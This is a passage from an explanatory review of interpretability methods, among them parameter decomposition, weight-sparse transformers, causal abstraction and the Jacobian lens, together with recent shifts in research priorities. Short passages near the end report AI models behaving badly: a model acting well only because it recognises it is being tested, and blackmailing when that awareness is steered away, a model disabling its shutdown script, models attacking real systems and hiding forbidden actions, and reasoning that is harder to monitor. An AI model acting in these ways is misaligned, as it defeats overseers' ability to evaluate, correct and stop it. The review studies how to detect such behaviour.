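| Each part at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important parts on, the loss rises by 0.23, so the correct token gets about 79 per cent of its original probability on a geometric average. The model does better when the supposedly unimportant parts are also on at random strengths, so some of them must still contribute. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the SAE for GPT-4 scored 10 per cent on the same measure when it replaced only one layer, whereas VPD replaces all the layers. The two models differ so much in size that the comparison is only a rough guide.

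They also compared VPD with transcoders on their own model by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active units, whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or the numbers those units contain. However, they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained the methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its performance depended less on which objective they used for testing.

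VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. If VPD split one mechanism into several overlapping parts and marked only one as important on each input, the random and adversarial tests would switch the others back on and make the output too large.

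The parts were about as easy to interpret as latents from ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. They measured interpretability by asking a language model to find the one text in a set on which a part was not active. VPD also works on attention, where its parts usually span several heads. In the second layer, one part of the query matrix is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It interacts with one part of the key matrix for words such as "there" and "it" before "is", and with another for "it".

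The weakest result comes from the adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of steps the search could take to find a damaging ablation of the unimportant parts:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition isn't at all robust to searches of 160 steps or more, but argue that perfect robustness wouldn't be desirable, because a strong enough search could combine many tiny, meaningless effects to break even a correct decomposition. To limit this, they make the search use the same ablation for every text in a batch. This defence is reasonable, but there is still no clear way to decide how many steps a correct decomposition should survive.

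Another test is whether the parts allow precise changes to a model. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. In *Exploration: Fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training worked better when it changed only the one part whose description mentioned German and nothing else. Both demonstrations are small, but they use the weights directly, which is harder with a transcoder because its latents aren't part of the model.

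Olah and colleagues doubt the assumption that mechanisms add up in the weights. Suppose a network must double two features, and superposition has stored them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each mechanism contributed its own weight of 2, the sum would be 4, quadrupling both features. The shared weight could be called a single mechanism, but when two mechanisms only partly share their weights, it is less clear what the components should be.

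Decomposition also relies on mechanisms being used at different times. In the discussion of *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that the circuits behind something like deception might be active on a large share of tokens. A VPD researcher replied that the method had captured a general mechanism for attending to the previous token, which the model uses almost everywhere, but agreed that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all were active on every token. The post calls the approach more or less ready for models people care about, though 67 million weights is still very small. Turner and colleagues also expect virtual weights between VPD's parts to contain interference, because those parts communicate through the same narrow stream.

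### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can also prevent most interference by training a model with very few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense models and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many places.

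To find circuits, researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each and trained a mask to remove as many parts of the model as possible while keeping good performance on each task. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average. At the same level of performance, circuits from a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model with a similar overall loss.

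One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as a value, which tells the model which mark to write.

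The circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. This prediction held in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defends the approach as a straightforward way to guarantee sparse connections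 without interference weights, though at a "terrible cost".

Removing weights from a trained model, or pruning it, would take much less compute but may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular, but not its computation.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the models share some representations, but don't yet establish that they use the same circuits.

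### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple stories. As before, sparse models tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the pruning method had created mechanisms that the full model didn't use.

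Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The pruning method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The larger size is some reassurance, but the method shouldn't find an accurate circuit at all for a task the model never learned.

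Some nodes also play different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name when the model predicts a pronoun. The pruned circuit attends equally to every word and gets the right answer because its remaining value nodes respond mainly to names. Another node responds to male names in the full model, but in the circuit it responds to female names, with the opposite sign.

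The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. Drori used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every sentence used for pruning, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name's gender or choose the opposite of the second name's. These rules give different pronouns when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 met the accuracy target, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences.

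Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The experiments also replaced the removed activations with zeros, because this made the circuits smaller. Drori suspects that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful but larger circuits. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition explained that the problem could arise because a method that can choose which of many parts to remove can find a set whose effects cancel in a way that gives the right answer. The commenter recommended random or adversarial ablations, which VPD uses for the same reason.

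In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight should matter, such as after an opening quotation mark. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25 per cent. Rules that applied to more than half of all positions didn't count.

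| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on the original text | Weights with a rule that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore made individual weights much easier to interpret, and this result doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticised. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no short rule that reliably described when they mattered.

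## Testing a whole explanation: causal abstraction and its limits

Researchers can be right about what every head or latent in a circuit does and still be wrong about how these parts work together. Causal abstraction tests the whole explanation, which consists of a high-level algorithm with a few named variables and an alignment that assigns each variable to a part of the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to study how networks reason about sentences.

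The test uses interchange interventions. Researchers run the network on a base input but replace the activations of one aligned part with those from a source input. This is ordinary activation patching, except that they also make the matching replacement in the algorithm. The algorithm's output is then an exact prediction of the patched network's output.

Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds three digits by adding the first two, storing the partial sum at some location L, and then adding the third. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the partial sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), the partial sum is 9. Putting the source's partial sum into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 12 when it runs on the base input with L's activations replaced by those from the source run.

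An output of 12 is weak evidence on its own, though. Each source digit is 3 more than the matching base digit, so copying information about any two of the digits gives 12. A less regular source input is more informative:

| What L really holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| First + second | 12 | 14 |
| First and second, stored separately | 12 | 14 |
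| Second + third | 12 | 17 |
| First only | 9 | 9 |
| The total | 15 | 20 |

The hypothesis therefore has to hold for every pair of inputs, which here means a million pairs, since there are 1,000 possible inputs. The share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. But even a perfect score can't distinguish the first two rows of the table.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the general condition as

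τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. If the condition always holds, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

In the 2021 study, a version of BERT solved 88 per cent of a set of difficult logic problems, while an LSTM, an older type of network, solved 46 per cent. The researchers compared both with the step-by-step algorithm that had produced the correct answers. BERT's activations partly matched the algorithm's intermediate steps, but the LSTM's did not.

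### Searching for the right axes

That study looked for each variable in its own group of activations, but variables can also share neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should output True only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

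h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

One example is a network that rotates its two binary inputs, p and q, by 20 degrees to get activations h₁ and h₂. It outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should then give True. But the swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54, the network outputs False, and the guess fails. If we first rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is p and the second is q, and every swap gives the predicted output.

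Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation like this one:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each variable gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotate back, and finish the run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent. The network's own weights don't change.

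A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The correct answer for (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, C) it is false because only one does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found an alignment with 100 per cent accuracy in the first layer, while the best alignment with unrotated neurons reached 73 per cent.

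Researchers can also use DAS to find evidence against an algorithm. One alternative algorithm stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. It always gives the right answer on ordinary inputs, but its interchange accuracy in the same layer was only 52 per cent, about the same as guessing.

### Scrubbing out what shouldn't matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by making only replacements that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. If L holds the partial sum, replacing its activations on (1, 2, 3) with those on (3, 0, 8) should leave the output at 6, because the first two digits add up to 3 in both. The output would change to 8 if L held only the first digit, or to 9 if it held the sum of the second and third.

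The procedure works backwards from the output. Wherever the hypothesis assigns a variable to a part of the network, the procedure picks a random input that gives the variable the same value, then repeats the process for everything that feeds into that part. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from unrelated inputs. The researchers make all these replacements in one run and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

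They applied this to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Under their most detailed hypothesis, the model kept 72 per cent of its performance, with up to 51 inputs spliced into a single run. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simple textbook account preserved only 35 per cent of performance. This rose to 86 per cent when they revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to let more information through from the first layer.

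The two methods detect different mistakes. DAS gives a low score when there is no subspace of the chosen size that researchers can swap to control the supposed variable. Causal scrubbing gives a low score when an explanation leaves out information that the model's output depends on, but it doesn't penalise an explanation that includes too much. An explanation that treated every detail of the network as important would score 100 per cent, because it would allow no replacements.

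Some explanations also pass because they leave things out. Suppose interference adds two noise terms to an output, each with a variance of 1. If the terms always rise and fall together, their sum has a variance of 4. If scrubbing draws them from two separate inputs, the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed model is then less noisy than the real one, which can hide damage done elsewhere.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that causal scrubbing had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris thinks no one has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. A commenter replied that other researchers had used the method to confirm explanations of several tiny models, including ones that do modular arithmetic.

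### From agreement to mechanism

Suppose an algorithm and its alignment score 100 per cent. To conclude that the network really works this way, we also need to believe that:

- the patched network reaches its answer by the route it normally uses
- no incompatible explanation would score just as well
- the search for an alignment could have failed
- the interventions tested are a fair sample of those the claim covers.

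Researchers have found problems with each of these.

### A route the model doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how the first can fail, using a network that outputs its input, x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The signal goes through h₃, because the output does not depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero.

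We can now patch from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1, but only along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The two activation vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their difference, (4, 0, 4), has the projection (2, 2, 0) onto the diagonal. Adding this to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the patch leaves h₃ unchanged. The patch works because the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, produces a change in h₂, which does affect the output but normally doesn't vary with x.

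A similar effect is possible in any transformer MLP with more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small's MLPs map 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal that determines which name's position the name movers in the indirect-object circuit avoid. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which had seemed to contribute little to the circuit, and the residual stream after that layer.

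| What they copied from the other prompt | Reduction in the right name's lead | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

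The direction in the MLP seems to carry nearly half of the signal, but copying the entire MLP, which includes this direction, doesn't have that effect. Removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read also eliminates most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, which is good evidence that the model uses it. DAS can therefore find a real variable, but we can't tell from its score alone whether it has.

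In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can cover even intuitive and desirable explanations, including ones that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

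The objection to the definition is partly justified for the three-unit network. Because that network is linear, we can rotate its hidden units without changing what it computes, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one such rotation makes the diagonal play the role of h₃. The network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which of the two directions is the real one. In GPT-2, however, a similar change of axes would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream's. The failure of the whole-MLP patch also doesn't depend on how we define an illusion.

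One could still defend the MLP direction by arguing that the MLP holds two copies of the signal that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because their argument predicts such a direction in almost every MLP that lies between two parts of the model that communicate.

### Several explanations for one network

Two explanations that contradict each other can also both get a perfect score. Suppose the adding network has three hidden neurons that each copy one digit, and an output neuron that adds all three at once. One algorithm adds the first two digits first, and we can align their sum with the first two neurons. Swapping in these neurons' values from another input always gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, so it scores 100 per cent. Another algorithm adds the last two digits first, and it also scores 100 per cent if we align their sum with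 the last two neurons. The algorithms differ on which two digits are added first, but the network adds all three at once.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in networks that computed simple logical functions such as XOR and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in different places.

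Each description of the adding network is true in a limited sense, because the network's output depends on the first two neurons only through their sum. You can safely use any of these descriptions to predict what happens when both neurons change together, but not what happens when only one of them changes. Each description is also wrong about the order in which the network calculates.

Further tests can rule out some rival explanations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. Using DAS, they found a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car", with 100 per cent accuracy. They then searched this variable's subspace for the identity of one of the words, and found it with 98 per cent accuracy. So BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The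 same check on the network that compares pairs of objects scored about 50 per cent, so that network does seem to store whether a pair matches. However, this kind of check only rules out alternatives that someone has thought of.

### When the map does the work

DAS uses rotations, which are linear. Geiger, Wu and colleagues note that the method would also make sense with invertible, differentiable nonlinear maps, and the general theory allows any one-to-one map. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that allowing any such map makes the test uninformative. Under fairly mild conditions, such as different inputs producing different activations, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm for its task.

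The adding task shows why. Suppose a network stores its three digits as one number, so (1, 2, 3) becomes 123, and a later part reads off the digits and adds them. The network never holds a partial sum at this point. But the activation identifies the whole input, so a map can calculate any variable we like from it:

1. Turn each activation into three coordinates: the sum of the first two digits, the third digit, and the first digit. Then 123 becomes (3, 3, 1) and 456 becomes (9, 6, 4).
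2. Swap the first coordinate, which gives (9, 3, 1).
3. Map this back to an activation. The first digit is 1 and the first two add up to 9, so the second is 8 and the activation is 183.
4. Run the rest of the network, which outputs 1 + 8 + 3 = 12, exactly as the algorithm predicts.

Some swaps would need a second digit below 0 or above 9, and the map can send these to any spare activation that produces the right total. If the later part of the network rounds its input, there are many such activations, including 183.1. The score is 100 per cent, but the map has done the addition. A different map would also score 100 per cent for an algorithm that starts with the last two digits.

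A rotation can't do this because the activation is a single number, and a rotation can at most flip its sign. Swapping the activation therefore replaces the whole input. The network outputs 15 instead of 12, and DAS correctly rejects the algorithm, but only because its maps are linear.

Restricting the search to linear maps is reasonable if models store variables linearly, which is the linear representation hypothesis. If a model stored a partial sum in a code like the onion codes found in GRUs, a linear search could miss it, and researchers would reject a correct explanation. A more flexible map might find the variable, but it might also make the model appear to store a variable that it doesn't. Interchange interventions can't show how flexible the map should be, so the choice of map needs separate support. Evidence of linearity elsewhere in the model isn't enough, because it may not transfer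 to other layers or features, as Lee and colleagues warn.

Even linear maps can sometimes fit an explanation to a network that hasn't learned it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the object-comparison task at chance. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the interchange accuracy. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the accuracy rose, because there was more random structure to search through. They take this as reassurance that DAS can't create behaviour from nothing, but it also means that a good score in a very wide layer needs to be compared with the score from a random network.

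### Making the tests harder to pass

These tests have no agreed standard, and Barez and colleagues were still proposing a common framework for evaluating claims in 2026. Besides keeping the maps linear and low-dimensional, the simplest safeguard is to score an alignment on inputs that were not used to find it. The researchers measured the DAS accuracies above on the same data they used to learn the rotations. Testing on new inputs would detect a map that had memorised its training pairs, but not the map for 123, because that map works on every input.

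Researchers can also look for the inputs or interventions most likely to break an explanation. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis wherever they would change its score the most. This would reveal the omissions that let false explanations pass. VPD similarly searches for damaging ablations.

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps predict the results of new experiments. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study tested tools rather than particular causal abstractions, but an explanation that passed a similar test would be useful even if it weren't unique.

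Researchers can also test the methods on networks whose mechanism is already known. They can set the weights by hand or train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). This kind of training optimizes the network to match the algorithm under interchange interventions, so the mechanism is known only as precisely as the interchange test can determine it. For example, a network trained to hold a partial sum might store the two digits separately and still pass the test.

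The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on shared tasks and models. One part scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for locating an algorithm's variables. On the second part, DAS did best, and SAE latents were no better than plain neurons. The comparison is useful, but it favors DAS, which trains on interchange interventions, because the benchmark also uses them for scoring.

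Sampling is the easiest of the four problems to fix. Researchers often check a score while an experiment is running and stop when it looks good, or concentrate on interventions they expect to fail. Either habit can invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. In July 2026, Asiaee proposed error bounds that allow for both.

To allow for repeated checking, the bounds have to hold at every sample size at once. In the simplest version, the margin of error after n tests is

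√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The values of δₙ add up to δ, the total chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for someone who fixes the number of tests in advance and checks the result only once. A more complicated version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduced the margin to about 0.005 on GPT-2 small.

Weighting each result corrects for deliberate searching. If a kind of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the population that the claim covers but 40 per cent of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. Some tests always come from the original population, which prevents any weight from becoming very large.

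The researcher still chooses the population of interventions, and that choice can determine the result. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The interventions swapped each of these neurons' activations between two images with a fixed probability. The best simplified network agreed with the original on 99.0 per cent of tests when that probability was 0.1, but on 68.9 per cent when it was 0.5.

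Asiaee also applied the bounds to circuits for the indirect-object task. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name, and it took 102 tests to certify that the true figure was at least 90 per cent. Restoring only three name movers recovered 96.4 per cent and took 110 tests to certify at the same threshold. The statistics are sound in both cases, but a circuit with only the name movers leaves out how the model knows which name to copy. Asiaee acknowledges that the bounds show how reliable a score is, not whether the explanation is right.

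## Whether a complete decomposition is needed

Mechanistic interpretability originally aimed to explain whole models, but certifying an explanation of even one small circuit is hard. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, whose hopes in 2021 included explaining current safety problems and perhaps anticipating those of future models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted something like an extremely accurate MRI scan of everything inside a model. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both stopped treating explaining whole models as their main goal.

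### Why two teams changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind researchers say they are disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. Dictionaries leave a reconstruction error, with no sign that it will disappear. Models compensate when researchers ablate a part, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name movers, so interventions give unclear results. Modern models also work through long chains of thought and tool calls, but an attribution graph covers only a single next token. Models designed to be interpretable seem unlikely to become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

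The team also thinks that simpler methods already work on important problems. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed misaligned behaviour 0 per cent of the time. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for being in a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this vector, which the researchers got by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

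DeepMind's team has made SAE research a lower priority. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error with fewer active latents, and learned little about whether the latents were useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected probes built on SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

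The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones. In one, they train a model to have a hidden goal and test whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. The team tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

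Wiblin says in the introduction to a podcast interview with Nanda that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. The DeepMind team is more cautious, calling ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several", but it wants even ambitious work to be judged by results on tasks instead of by reconstruction error.

Anthropic's reasons overlap with DeepMind's, but Anthropic puts more weight on monitoring. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main applications are detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does some basic science on how models think and how their training generalises,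 but it studies these questions at several levels of abstraction.

One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but it will work less often if this trend continues. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

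The two teams also differ in how they use objective tasks. DeepMind recommends using them to guide research, or finding one after about two weeks of free exploration. According to DeepMind, Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research.

### The case for describing everything

The most important argument for the original aim is that partial tools can't show that nothing was missed. For example, DeepMind's researchers mention that in the test of Sonnet 4.5, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from talking about being tested but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A researcher who had tried only those vectors could have concluded that the model was safe. Even with the vector that succeeded, we can't tell whether 8 per cent is the true rate or whether a better vector would reveal a higher one.

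A full decomposition at least leaves a remainder that researchers can measure. With VPD, for example, they can test how much worse the model gets without the parts that the method leaves out or marks as unimportant. A probe has no comparable remainder because it isn't meant to explain the rest of the activation. But even in a small language model, VPD's remainder is too large to be very reassuring, and a much smaller one could still contain a rarely used but very important mechanism.

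A second argument for a complete decomposition is that it could support edits and predictions in new situations. A steering vector from one set of prompts may work on similar prompts without showing what else the model uses that direction for. The weights apply to every input, so an explanation of them should also cover inputs that nobody has tried. Turner and colleagues describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, independently of context, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The same hope makes parameter decomposition and weight-sparse models attractive, since researchers can edit their parts or connections directly. So far, though, these methods have produced convincing edits and predictions only in small models, and some small circuits extracted from weight-sparse models failed on new prompts.

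DeepMind's standards make it difficult for such work to compete. The team expects researchers who study tiny language models to make an especially strong case that their work is useful, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to large ones. That worry is reasonable, but tiny models are also the only language models that anyone has come close to decomposing completely. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly objects to comparing the results of interpretability with those of black-box methods, which avoid the extra work that interpretability takes. Such comparisons select for projects that beat a baseline, which aren't necessarily the ones that improve understanding.

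One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, let alone within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. DeepMind answers in part that a proxy task can test understanding itself, since a researcher can use an explanation to predict an experiment's result. This seems to me the right standard for any single explanation, but it doesn't settle how long an ambitious method should have to meet it.

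The goal may also be closer than DeepMind's team thinks. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90 per cent of cases had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata also withdraws a famous piece of evidence for superposition, the InceptionV1 car detector whose signal spreads across dog neurons. Cammarata helped discover this circuit, but now reports that no later neuron uses the combined activity to recover the car signal.

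These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", and considers this reasonable growth. A stricter judge might call the neuron polysemantic. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers a less subjective measure. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent.

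Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

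If these results hold up, researchers may not need a dictionary to find readable units, but they would still have to explain the connections between them. Turner and colleagues found tens of millions of helpful virtual weights in a tiny model. Many of these weights connect tokens, which are readable from the start.

### Looking for one concept

Probes and steering vectors assume only that the concept of interest has a direction, not that every feature does. They need neither a dictionary nor a circuit, so they take little compute.

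Their advantage over SAEs on known concepts comes partly from labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labels and tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

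Researchers usually check a probe by intervening along its direction, but the Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows that this check may not be conclusive. If the model misbehaves more after steering, the cause could be that it no longer believes it is in a test, or the misbehaviour could be a side effect of the steering. DeepMind's team describes distinguishing between these explanations as a core difficulty.

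### The Jacobian lens

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to look for. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which doesn't have this restriction. It translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text.

The older logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as though it were the final vector. This often produces nonsense in early layers, because the model may represent the same thing differently there. The J-lens first estimates how a small change in the middle layer affects the final one. With h_ℓ,t as the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, it computes:

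J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and every position t′ from t onward. This gives one matrix per layer. W_U contains the stored vectors that turn the final activation into token scores, and norm is the usual rescaling.

Averaging over prompts separates what an activation generally means from how the model uses it on one prompt. Suppose moving along some direction raises the score of "Spain" by 1 on each of four prompts. On one of them, which asks for a capital, it also raises "Madrid" by 3. From that prompt alone, the direction seems to mean "Madrid". Over all four, "Spain" has the larger average effect, at 1 compared with 0.75 for "Madrid".

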